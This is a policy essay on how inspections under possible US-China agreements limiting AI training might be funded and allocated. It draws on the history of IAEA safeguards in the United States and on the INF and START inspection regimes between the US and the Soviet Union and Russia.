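# Who pays for inspection, and who gets inspected, in international agreements on AI development

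## What inspection costs, who can pay for it, and what symmetry means

States that agree to limit a dangerous technology usually want to check that the others are keeping the agreement, which is called verification. Its best-known form is inspection, in which one side sends people to look at the other side's sites. Inspection costs money, and nuclear arms control has needed such funding for decades. So has the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses accounting, inspections and monitoring, together called safeguards, to check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The way inspections were funded helped determine which countries received many inspectors and which received few, sometimes under rules that looked even-handed on paper. Researchers have begun to draft agreements that would limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI), and any such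 agreement would also need someone to pay for its inspectors.

### How states check on each other

Some checks need no help from the state being inspected. Rival states can photograph its buildings by satellite and intercept its communications, using tools that arms controllers call national technical means. Other checks work only if the inspected state takes part. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls the two kinds unilateral and cooperative, and considers both useful. In a cooperative check, the inspecting party sends inspectors to sites that the inspected party owns. Between rivals, each state normally inspects the other.

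Cooperative verification tends to start with a declaration, in which a state lists its relevant sites and what it does there. Routine inspections check that list on a regular schedule, while a challenge inspection investigates a specific suspicion, such as that a building was left off the list. Remote monitoring with cameras, seals and sensors continues after the inspectors leave. A satellite image of an unexplained building can justify a challenge inspection, and a declaration shows the inspecting party where to put its sensors. For AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into checking that declared uses of computing comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared uses are harder to budget for because inspectors don't know how many places they would have to search.

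Agreements often fix an inspection quota, the number of inspections a party may carry out or must accept in a year. The number is a political choice that technical need does not settle. In early 1963, according to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* (2026), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections were useful, but they also gave the inspectors a chance to spy. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government could accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and they never concluded the complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed on-site inspection.

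### What the money buys, and whose money it is

The costs of inspection include inspectors' salaries, travel and equipment, the research to develop that equipment, and the analysis of what inspectors bring back. The inspected site must also provide escorts, office space and security, and it loses working time while machines stand idle or staff answer questions.

Research and much of the equipment must be paid for before the first visit, and their cost changes little with the number of visits. The costs of pay, travel, hosting and lost time grow with every visit. A party that runs short of money can therefore save fastest by making fewer visits.

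Any price for the full set of AI inspection methods is provisional, because much of the equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues list devices that would tap the traffic between chips, sensors that would measure a data centre's power use, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and small computing clusters that both sides could trust to analyse the results. They expect that a determined state could get around these technical methods until research on them is much further along. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need much less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that picks loyal accomplices.

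Inspection can also expose secrets. To check whether a training run stayed under a limit, an inspector may ask how many chips a site holds, how they are connected and how busy they are. According to War on the Rocks, a rival could learn from the answers how fast the country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work. The article proposes a monitoring channel that separates the evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected party verify what information left the site. Whether anyone can build such a channel to withstand a hostile state is, in the article's word, "conjecture". Much of the cost of AI verification research comes from trying to build one.

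Four kinds of payer can cover these costs, and an agreement may combine them. If the inspecting party pays, each side buys as much inspection as it wants and can afford, so a rich or suspicious state will buy more. If the inspected party pays, the other side's budget no longer limits the number of visits, but the payer has a strong incentive to keep them few and short, and may gain influence over the inspectors it funds. Members of a common agency can instead split the bill by a fixed scale, under which each state's compulsory share is called its assessed contribution. This spreads the cost but gives the largest contributors a motive to hold down the total. Finally, donors can make voluntary contributions on top of the compulsory shares, often tied to a specific purpose, which may be inspecting another party.

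### Four meanings of symmetric inspection

Negotiators for rival powers will want inspection to be symmetric, meaning comparable for each party. Symmetry can refer to the legal right to inspect, the number of visits, the chance that inspectors catch a violation, or the burden on the inspected party. An agreement can be symmetric in one of these respects and very unequal in the others.

Suppose state A has 100 declared data centres and state B has 20, and their treaty gives each the right to make 20 visits a year to the other at its own expense. A is rich and makes all 20 visits, but B can pay for only four. Both states have complied with a treaty that gives them identical rights, but B has received five times as many visits as A.

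The gap in detection probability, the chance of catching a violation, is wider still. Suppose that one site in each country is breaking the rules, that inspectors pick sites at random and never visit the same one twice, and that a visit to the offending site always uncovers the violation. With *n* visits in a country with *N* sites, the detection probability is *n*/*N*. This is 4/100, or 4 per cent, for A and 20/20, or 100 per cent, for B.

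| Arrangement | Visits to A (100 sites) | Visits to B (20 sites) | Chance of catching A | Chance of catching B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rights, each side pays its own inspectors | 4 | 20 | 4% | 100% |
| Equal visits | 20 | 20 | 20% | 100% |
| Equal chance of detection | 50 | 10 | 50% | 50% |

With equal visits, perhaps with a common fund making up B's shortfall, A would still be only a fifth as likely as B to be caught. To give both sides a 50 per cent chance of being caught, the treaty would have to allow 50 visits to A and only ten to B, and A's government would have to defend that at home as equal treatment. Whether the burden would then be equal depends on how one counts it. A would host five times as many visits in total, but the same number per site. If A's data centres are also larger, a lost day at one of them costs more. Real inspectors would not choose sites at random and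 would miss things, so actual figures would differ, but equality of one of the four kinds would still not ensure the others. Something like the first row of the table happened in civilian nuclear inspection, where the United States gave the IAEA a right to inspect that the agency used sparingly.

### Why AI proposals check computing hardware

Developers make an AI model from data, algorithms and compute, the computing capacity that trains the model and later runs it. Data and algorithms are information, which people can easily copy and hide. Compute consists mostly of specialised chips in data centres, and chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and fit with controls. Harack and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot reliably learn what a computer is calculating without its owner's cooperation, and that this cooperation is easiest to organise around the chips. A rival can also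 find a large cluster of chips more easily because it draws a lot of power, needs cooling and depends on a supply chain with few firms.

However, compute is an imperfect thing to measure. One cluster may serve commercial products, research and the military at once. Better algorithms let a developer get more capability from the same number of calculations, so a limit that constrains developers today may do little in a few years. A developer might also spread one training run over many small sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that this will become practical with little loss of efficiency, in which case verification has to cover small data centres as well as large ones. This may be the most important assumption for the cost of inspection, because it determines how many sites need inspecting.

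Four proposals supply most of the detail on how AI inspection might work. The most demanding is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs and tracks AI chips. It was published in November 2025 by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, released in July 2025, covers several kinds of agreement. It finds that compliance with rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be within a few years, given special verification hardware in data centres and a jointly checked data centre to process sensitive evidence. Baker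 and colleagues released a working paper the same month, written mainly at the research organisation RAND and not yet formally peer-reviewed. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, of which one is built into the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has Chinese and Western authors, was published through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026. It sorts the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and notes that they differ in maturity.

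These proposals differ greatly in how much they would inspect. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. To enforce this, it would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a small company or a university department could afford. Such a low limit is easier to understand given how much 16 chips can compute. If one H100 manages about 10^15 calculations a second in practice, 16 of them would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the ban in about two years.

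Scher and colleagues also expect that inspectors will at first need ongoing physical access to the chips, which suggests something closer to resident staff than to a few visits a year. They hope that tamper-resistant controls on the chips will later reduce the number of inspections. That would shift spending from salaries and travel to research and hardware, and might also change who pays.

### Where diplomacy stands

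As of December 2026, no known international agreement on AI provides for inspections. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft does not exist. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the United Nations brought its 193 member states together in Geneva in 2026 for the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But the consent of the United States and China matters most, and those two have not gone beyond talks.

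The US and Chinese governments first held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue did not continue under the next US administration. The two governments held a new one in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, around Xi's state visit to the United States, they agreed to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

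President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI but contained no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The most specific result came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

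Trump's position is unclear. According to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*, he told Fox News that he and Xi both want AI rules for safety. Yet he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and his Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips in the week of the summit. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considered an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

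Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which predates the autumn meetings, likewise expected a patchwork of technical channels and confidence-building measures to emerge over one to two years or more. It attributes much of the difficulty to missing institutions. In both countries, the agencies with authority lack the expertise to evaluate advanced models, and the people who can do so mostly lack authority. If that is right, even two willing governments would have trouble choosing inspectors.

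Under an accord with the US administration, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor themselves by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their AI models, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*.

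## How inspection of civilian nuclear plants in the United States stayed small

The United States has given the IAEA the right to inspect some 300 nuclear facilities, and since 1981 the agency has sent inspectors to about 20 of them. Both the broad right and its limited use stem from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, but the treaty does not require the five to accept these safeguards.

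### The objection and the offer

For many years from the late 1950s, according to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, nobody seriously proposed that the agency inspect states that had nuclear weapons. In 1962 it arranged to apply safeguards to four American reactors, but only because the US government had invited it to test its procedures on plants of different designs. The exemption began to matter with the NPT, which would make inspection compulsory and comprehensive for everyone else.

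In 1967, while governments were still negotiating the treaty, Japan and the non-nuclear-weapon states of the European Community objected to inspections, mainly for commercial reasons. They feared that inspections would interfere with running a plant efficiently and that inspectors with access to buildings and records would learn trade secrets, according to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. Von Baeckmann, in *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States*, also cites the economic burden and the risk of industrial espionage. American and British competitors would face neither problem. Negotiators tried and failed to write safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states into the treaty, and by late 1967 the dispute had become a serious obstacle to getting the big industrial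 countries to join.

President Lyndon Johnson answered on 2 December 1967 that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. He said that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA could apply them to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". The United Kingdom made a similar offer two days later. West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the importance of the offers, and the Bureau credits the offers with helping to bring key industrial countries into the treaty. Much of the offers' diplomatic value therefore came from the promise of inspection, years before any inspector visited a plant under it.

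### The bill, and Australia's way round it

In April 1970 the IAEA's Board of Governors set up a Safeguards Committee to draft the terms of the new inspection agreements, and nearly 50 governments took part. Financing was among the hardest subjects, and one delegate to the IAEA's General Conference that year called it the "most thorny issue" still open. In *safeguards: five views*, a 1971 collection by committee members, Ungerer recalls that a group of states outside the treaty mainly wanted to be sure they would not have to pay for safeguards, and that several developing countries inside the treaty sided with them. The committee eventually charged safeguards to the IAEA's regular budget, to which all members contribute, under an arrangement that in practice held developing countries' safeguards payments at their 1971 level.

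The American and British offers made this harder. Committee members recognised that those two countries would have as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states put together. Inspecting all of them would have doubled the number of facilities the IAEA had to cover and, according to the Bureau's history, required it to double its safeguards budget. This estimate was rough because it counted facilities rather than inspectors' working days, so it holds only if an average American or British plant takes about as much inspecting as an average plant elsewhere. Even so, the bill would clearly be large, and the countries the offers were meant to reassure would pay part of it.

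Australia proposed that the IAEA carry out full inspections in the United States and the United Kingdom only at facilities that were of advanced design or were sensitive in international competition. It could do less at the other eligible facilities. The reasoning was that a Japanese or German manufacturer had the most to lose if a rival's newest plant escaped inspection, and little to lose if an ordinary reactor did. Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed the proposal.

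The *Briefing Background Paper for Australian Delegatioin to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970) warned that if the IAEA extended its existing methods to the growing nuclear industries of most countries, costs within twenty years "could be extremely high" and efficiency low. It also asked for uniform and non-discriminatory safeguards. Two months earlier, *Submission from Corkery to McMahon* had summarised an agreed Australian position that safeguards should concentrate on the materials and facilities that mattered most, an early version of allocating inspections by risk.

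So the limit on inspecting American plants came from other countries, not the United States. Several countries that had demanded equal treatment in 1967 settled for a sample three or four years later, once they knew what full inspection would cost. They may have thought a sample was enough because their complaint had been about competition. Ungerer, who represented West Germany, seemed less satisfied. He wrote that the industrial states' fears had largely gone, but would disappear entirely only when civilian nuclear material in the weapon states was also adequately safeguarded.

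Australia and other states also wanted every eligible American facility to carry some of the burden, even if it was not inspected. After more consultation, the plan was for facilities the IAEA had not selected for inspection to send it their design information, let inspectors check that information on site, and keep and report accounts of their nuclear material. This would cost the agency less than routine inspection, but the IAEA feared that reports from all the eligible facilities would overwhelm its staff. The negotiators therefore made these lighter requirements selective too, and put them in a protocol to the agreement. The IAEA could ask any or all of the eligible facilities to report but did not have to, so the requirements ended up applying only to the facilities it picked.

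### What the agreement let each side do

The United States and the IAEA signed their agreement in November 1977, and it took effect on 9 December 1980. It is a voluntary offer agreement, in which a recognised nuclear-weapon state lets the IAEA choose civilian facilities to inspect from the state's own list. All five nuclear-weapon states eventually signed one. According to *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013), an article on the blog Arms Control Wonk, the American and British agreements in theory give the IAEA the access that Johnson had promised, while the other three are narrower.

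The preamble of the American agreement explains much of what followed. According to it, the agreement's purpose is to encourage countries to join the NPT by showing them that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage, and it is in the interest of IAEA members for the agency to spend no more on the agreement than that purpose requires. The IAEA therefore had to inspect American plants only enough to show foreign competitors that they were not being treated unfairly, which was a different standard from being able to conclude that no material had gone into weapons.

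Under the articles, the United States decides which facilities go on the list and may add or remove them as it sees fit. The IAEA alone selects facilities from that list, although it must take into account a US requirement to avoid discriminating between similar American firms. At a selected plant, inspectors follow the same procedures as at a similar plant in a non-nuclear-weapon state. Each side bears its own costs, but the IAEA must also pay for any extra measurements or samples its inspectors request, and for extraordinary US expenses it has agreed to in advance.

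The United States also kept the right to move nuclear material from a selected facility to one that is not on the list. It has to notify the IAEA beforehand, and safeguards end when the material leaves. It can withdraw a whole facility from the list in the same way, or without advance notice in exceptional circumstances. No country that had given up nuclear weapons could do this, because moving material out of inspectors' sight is the violation that safeguards in those countries are meant to detect.

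These provisions set no minimum number of facilities or visits. When the Board of Governors approved the agreement in September 1976, the IAEA's Director General told it that the agency would choose facilities by Australia's criteria. The low level of inspection was therefore the declared plan before the agreement took effect.

### How few plants inspectors visited

The United States began with a list of more than 200 eligible facilities. In early 1981 the IAEA selected three of them for inspection, two commercial power reactors and a plant that made reactor fuel. The following year it chose two more fuel plants for reporting only. About every two years until 1988, it released the fuel plant and two reactors it was inspecting and picked different ones. This spread the burden among American firms, and by the end of 1984 every commercial plant making fuel for power reactors had been selected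 for either inspection or reporting only. The agency also selected a new enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, which used gas centrifuges, an advanced and commercially sensitive technology of the kind described in Australia's criteria. Inspectors had limited unannounced access to its centrifuge halls from August 1983 until the US government abandoned the project two years later.

From 1990 to 1993 the IAEA selected no American facility for inspection "due to budgetary constraints", according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a guide from DTIRP, the US Defense Department's programme for preparing sites for treaty inspections. Inspections resumed in 1994, after President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would place nuclear material it no longer needed for defence under safeguards. The United States reimbursed the IAEA for the cost.

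According to the same guide, whose figures date from about 2005, inspectors were visiting four of the more than 250 eligible American facilities every month, for a total of 48 visits a year. In the non-nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA was carrying out more than 2,000 inspections a year and applied safeguards at more than 900 facilities in 71 countries. That averages a little over two inspections a year for each safeguarded facility, against roughly one every five years for each eligible American one. The American average is misleading, though, because the four selected sites had more visits than a typical plant abroad and nearly all the others had none, so inspectors could not have found a violation there.

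Inspections were also few over a longer period. *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, an abstract from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), counts over 700 inspections since 1981 at about 20 of roughly 300 eligible facilities. The abstract is undated but mentions future work in 2017, which implies about 20 inspections a year over some 35 years. In 1999 alone, the IAEA carried out just over 2,200 inspections worldwide (Goldschmidt 1999, *The IAEA Safeguards System Moves into the 21st Century*).

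By December 2020 the IAEA was still inspecting only one American facility, a government storage vault at Savannah River in South Carolina, according to the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*. Three commercial fuel plants and a commercial enrichment plant sent accounting reports but were not inspected. According to the NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*, the IAEA had selected no NRC-licensed facilities, which include the country's commercial reactors, for inspection since 2010.

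The other nuclear-weapon states also have short lists of facilities under IAEA safeguards. The table shows the facilities under safeguards during 2022, compiled by Hiroshima for Global Peace, a disarmament site, from the agency's annual report. The last column, taken from the same site's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT*, shows whether a supplementary agreement lets the IAEA request complementary access, its term for visits beyond routine inspections.

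| State | Facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2022 | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|
| China | One power reactor, one enrichment plant | No |
| France | One fuel plant, one reprocessing plant, one enrichment plant | Yes |
| Russia | One storage facility | No |
| United Kingdom | One enrichment plant, two storage facilities | Yes |
| United States | One storage facility | Yes |

That is ten facilities in five countries with some of the world's largest nuclear industries. The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it makes there. According to Nuclear Engineering International, in 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations across all 190 states where it applied safeguards. Verification activities are a broader category than inspections. The IAEA's formal conclusion for the five nuclear-weapon states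 that year covered only material in "selected facilities".

The British and French entries understate how closely outsiders have watched those two countries. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, has its own safeguards inspectorate. NTI's *New Paper Reviews Expanded Safeguards*, which summarises a paper by the safeguards expert John Carlson, notes that Euratom's safeguards applied to all civilian facilities in both countries, while the IAEA selected only a few. Britain has since left Euratom, and its national nuclear regulator took over safeguards at the end of 2020. Euratom's record helps explain the American case because it shows that international inspectors could cover a nuclear-weapon state's whole civilian industry when an institution had the mandate and the funds.

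### Was money the reason?

Arms Control Wonk gives cost as the main reason the IAEA has inspected so little in the nuclear-weapon states, but ties this to a second point, that safeguarding one more facility there would usually be worth little or nothing. The documents support the cost explanation well. The doubling estimate came before Australia's compromise, which became the rule for choosing plants. Under the preamble, the agency is not to overspend. When its budget tightened around 1990, the agency stopped selecting plants in the United States, and it resumed with American money. During Mohamed ElBaradei's twelve years as Director General, until 2009, the agency's policy was to add safeguards in nuclear-weapon states only for a specific benefit or if a member state would pay.

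Yet cost cannot be the whole explanation. In 1970 the committee was considering two groups of facilities of about equal size, which it expected to cost about the same to inspect. It accepted the cost for the non-nuclear-weapon states and declined most of the cost for the other group. The inspections differed in their usefulness. An inspector could help establish that West Germany or Japan was not making a bomb, but the United States was already known to have nuclear weapons.

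Inspectors in the United States could not show disarmament either. If the IAEA had checked every fuel rod at one American reactor and found nothing missing, the United States could still legally have made weapons from material held elsewhere and moved the reactor's own material out of safeguards after giving notice. The few inspections that were affordable therefore revealed almost nothing about weapons. According to Arms Control Wonk, inspections would be more valuable if they covered all peaceful activities in a nuclear-weapon state, because inspectors could then confirm that none of the material from those activities was going to the military. But this would require the complete coverage that the committee had found too expensive, and even that would not show that the state had stopped making weapons.

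A few inspections may have been enough for the agreement's stated purpose, which was to show foreign firms that their American rivals faced the same burden. The rotation of the 1980s did this fairly well for fuel plants but less well for reactors, of which the IAEA inspected only two at a time. After that, more visits would have added little. Later selections had other purposes. The NRC lists facilities involved in international trade, facilities where the IAEA could learn something useful for its work in other countries, and facilities that the US government had asked the IAEA to safeguard.

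The American list of facilities open to inspection grew to about 300, and the IAEA did not inspect some 280 of them, although it had permission to. American control of the list therefore explains less than it might seem to about why inspection stayed small. A government that fears inspectors can keep its plants off such a list, and the narrower Russian and Chinese offers may have had that effect. The American right to withdraw material limited inspection less directly, because it reduced what an inspector could prove and so made each visit harder to justify in a tight budget.

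From 1994 the United States covered the cost of inspections on its territory, but the money went mainly to inspecting government stores of surplus weapons material, where the United States wanted to show that it was not reversing its disarmament. If cost had been the only obstacle, the IAEA might have resumed rotating through commercial plants. In other countries too, an interested party often determined what was inspected. Arms Control Wonk reports that the IAEA inspects a Russian-supplied enrichment plant in China because Russia required it in the supply agreement, and plutonium in France and the United Kingdom because some customers' reprocessing contracts require it.

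The most plausible explanation is that inspection stayed small because of both its narrow purpose and its cost. Governments were unwilling to pay much for inspections that served such a narrow purpose, and the high cost of full coverage deterred even states that disliked the inequality from insisting on it. Some of those states have kept complaining. A conference of NPT members in 2010 called for wider safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states, but "taking into account the availability of IAEA resources". In June 2013 a member of the IAEA's board urged all five nuclear-weapon states to widen their safeguards offers, especially for enrichment and reprocessing plants. At the same meeting, the board failed to agree on the agency's budget for the coming year.

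### What carries over to an agreement that binds both powers

If the five nuclear-weapon states bound themselves to a limit, they would have more reason to accept full inspection, and others would have more reason to fund it. The nearest nuclear example is a treaty Clinton proposed in 1993 to end the production of fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs) for weapons. Arms Control Wonk calls the value of safeguards under such a treaty "indisputable", since inspectors would be checking a promise that the five states had actually made.

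Later estimates were all well above the extra cost that had discouraged the Safeguards Committee in 1970. Soon after Clinton's proposal, the IAEA calculated internally that safeguards on all civilian nuclear activities in the nuclear-weapon states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that inspecting all nuclear material at about 875 locations in the five nuclear-weapon states and India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days a year, compared with 8,200 for the IAEA's existing work. In 2013 people in Vienna were speaking of about three times the safeguards budget, or perhaps more than $300 million a year. These figures cover different sets of sites and partly different tasks, so they do not show a trend.

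An agreement that capped AI training in both the United States and China would be more like this proposed treaty than Johnson's offer. Each side would have promised the same thing, so an inspection in either country could reveal a real violation, and the argument that extra visits are worth nothing would be much weaker. A clause like the one in the American preamble, which limits spending to what the purpose requires, allows very little when the purpose is to reassure commercial rivals, but it would allow a great deal for detecting a superpower's secret training run.

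The danger of granting a right to inspect without setting a minimum number of inspections does apply to AI. The IAEA could stop selecting American facilities for four years without anyone breaching the agreement, because the text let the agency decide how many to inspect and the agency had a fixed budget. An AI inspectorate with the same freedom would also be tempted to cut inspections when funds ran short. It would probably cut first where visits were most expensive or the host most difficult, so the cuts could fall mainly on one of the two countries.

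Exemptions for national security could also recreate the nuclear problem in an AI agreement. If a government could take a data centre off the declared list whenever it started military work there, inspectors would be able to report what happens at the selected sites but little about the country as a whole, roughly as in the United States now. The problem may be worse for AI than for nuclear power, because operators can switch chips to military work without moving them.

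The nuclear precedent fits best if the United States and China lead a larger coalition, as Scher and colleagues propose. Countries that host many data centres but do not lead in AI could have their companies inspected closely while companies in the two leading countries received only a few visits a year. Japan and the European states objected to a similar arrangement in 1967. They had enough influence over the NPT's success to get an offer in return, but the inspection budget was too small to make full use of it.

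## Each side inspects the other at its own expense

The United States and the Soviet Union each trained their own inspectors, flew them to the other's missile bases and paid most of the cost of their work, so no common budget limited how often they visited. Three treaties followed this pattern. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. START I, signed in 1991, reduced their long-range nuclear forces, and New START replaced it in 2011.

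### Why a government might prefer to pay for its own inspectors

A state that pays for its own inspectors does not depend on other states' contributions, or on a board where the inspected party has a say over the budget. The IAEA, which does depend on its members, halted inspections in the United States in the early 1990s because its budget was tight. A state that suspects its rival can spend more without asking anyone, up to the treaty's limit. Its spending then tends to follow its fear of being cheated, which is probably a better guide than what an agency's members agreed to pay last year.

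Governments also tend to trust their own inspectors more than an international agency's. START I's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* required inspectors to be citizens of the country that sent them. The host could reject an inspector only over a criminal indictment or conviction, or because it had expelled that person before. Inspectors could keep their equipment under their own locks and seals, and they could not disclose their findings without their own government's consent. A government that feared a violation therefore got the evidence first-hand and could decide what it meant without first persuading the other members of an agency.

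Each side also had a reason not to obstruct inspections, because a government that kept a visiting team waiting had to expect the same treatment when it sent its own. A state that obstructs an agency's inspectors may face complaints and perhaps sanctions, but it has no inspectors of its own abroad who could be obstructed in return.

START I made obstruction easy to recognise. For most types of inspection, a team gave 16 hours' notice of its arrival and named the site only after it had landed. The host then had nine hours to get the team to most kinds of site. If the escorts thought a piece of the team's equipment could be used for something else, such as spying, they could impound it, but they had to explain why, and both sides recorded any disagreement in a joint document. A government could therefore tell a delay from a refusal, and had a written record to cite if it retaliated.

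### Which side paid for what

The inspecting side does not cover every cost. For short visits under START I, the host paid for the inspectors' meals, lodging, local transport and medical care, and for parking and guarding their aircraft. The inspecting side paid for the aircraft's fuel and ground services.

For permanent monitoring, the INF Treaty allowed each side to keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) describes how thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 to watch the Hercules plant, which had made the American Pershing II missile. The Americans chose the factory that made the Soviet SS-20 in Votkinsk, near the Urals, which was then closed to foreigners. At the Utah plant, the inspectors checked every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile. The inspecting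 side paid for its inspectors' stay and for any concrete, lumber, groundwork or telephone lines it asked the host to provide for the monitoring post.

| Cost | INF Treaty | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Meals, lodging and local transport on short visits | Host | Host |
| Parking and guarding the aircraft | Host | Host |
| Aircraft fuel and servicing | Visitor | Visitor |
| Lodging and meals of permanent monitors at the plant | Visitor | Visitor |
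| Upkeep of monitoring equipment at the plant | Visitor | Visitor |
| Medical care of permanent monitors at the plant | Visitor | Host |

Letting the host pay for short visits had practical advantages. The host chose the hotel, the bus and the route, so it could have overcharged visitors if they had been paying. When the host paid, it could keep its spending down, since away from the airport START I required only lodging "sufficient to permit inspectors to sleep". And as long as both sides made about the same number of visits, their hosting costs roughly cancelled out. The inspection quota was necessary because without it a government could have raised its rival's costs by sending more teams.

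Permanent monitors are a much larger and more open-ended expense. The treaties made the inspecting side pay, so each side had a reason to keep monitors at a plant only while it thought the information was worth the money. The drawback was that governments that distrusted each other had to keep track of what they owed each other. The State Department's *Annex 14 Settlement of Accounts* (2002) sets out how the START I parties settled the costs of aircraft services, the monitors' upkeep and the tapes on which they copied data from missile tests.

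New START was simpler. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*, the agreement ended permanent monitoring at missile factories and instead required each side to notify the other within 48 hours when a missile or other treaty-limited item left a factory. This saved the cost of resident staff but made each side rely more on the other's reports. For the remaining inspections, the *Annex on Inspection Activities* replaced some of the bookkeeping with an instruction that the commander of the inspectors' aircraft pay the servicing bill.

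### How fully both sides used equal quotas

The INF Treaty achieved its purpose. The Soviet Union eliminated the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles in May 1991, and the leaders of the American and Soviet teams signed the inspection report together (Harahan, 2019, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*).

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, up to ten at sites with deployed weapons (Type One) and up to eight at sites with only non-deployed ones (Type Two). The *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that both sides used all 18 in 2011. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* shows that the United States had made 14 visits and Russia 12 by October of the second treaty year. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters that one side's inspection often followed the other's within days, according to Air & Space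 Forces Magazine.

They kept this up for most of a decade. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021) counts 328 inspections by the two sides together between February 2011 and the start of April 2020, when the pandemic stopped them. Each side was allowed 18 a year, or 324 between them over nine years, and the tenth treaty year had begun only about two months earlier. The total doesn't show how many inspections each country made, but neither can have left many unused, so money does not seem to have held either back.

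The number of visits is a poor measure of how much inspection a treaty provides. START I allowed 28 inspections a year, and some in Washington worried that New START's 18 were too few. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that START I's inspections had covered 70 sites in four countries, while New START covered only 35, all in Russia. It quoted Admiral Mike Mullen, then the top US military officer, as saying that there would be almost twice as many inspections per facility. By a simple count, the rate rose from 0.4 visits per site a year to about 0.5, an increase of less than a third. Mullen's figure holds only if each of New START's Type One visits counts double, because it could check data that had taken two visits under START I. That is a fair way to count if those visits really did the work of two. It also matters for the budget, since doing more on each trip saves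 on flights, escorts and lost working time.

### How the inspections stopped

When two countries inspect each other with no agency behind the inspections, the right to inspect lapses with the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* notes that START I expired on 5 December 2009 and that the United States and Russia signed its successor, New START, the following April. New START did not take effect until February 2011, so for 14 months neither side had a treaty right to inspect the other's long-range forces, though both could have afforded to continue.

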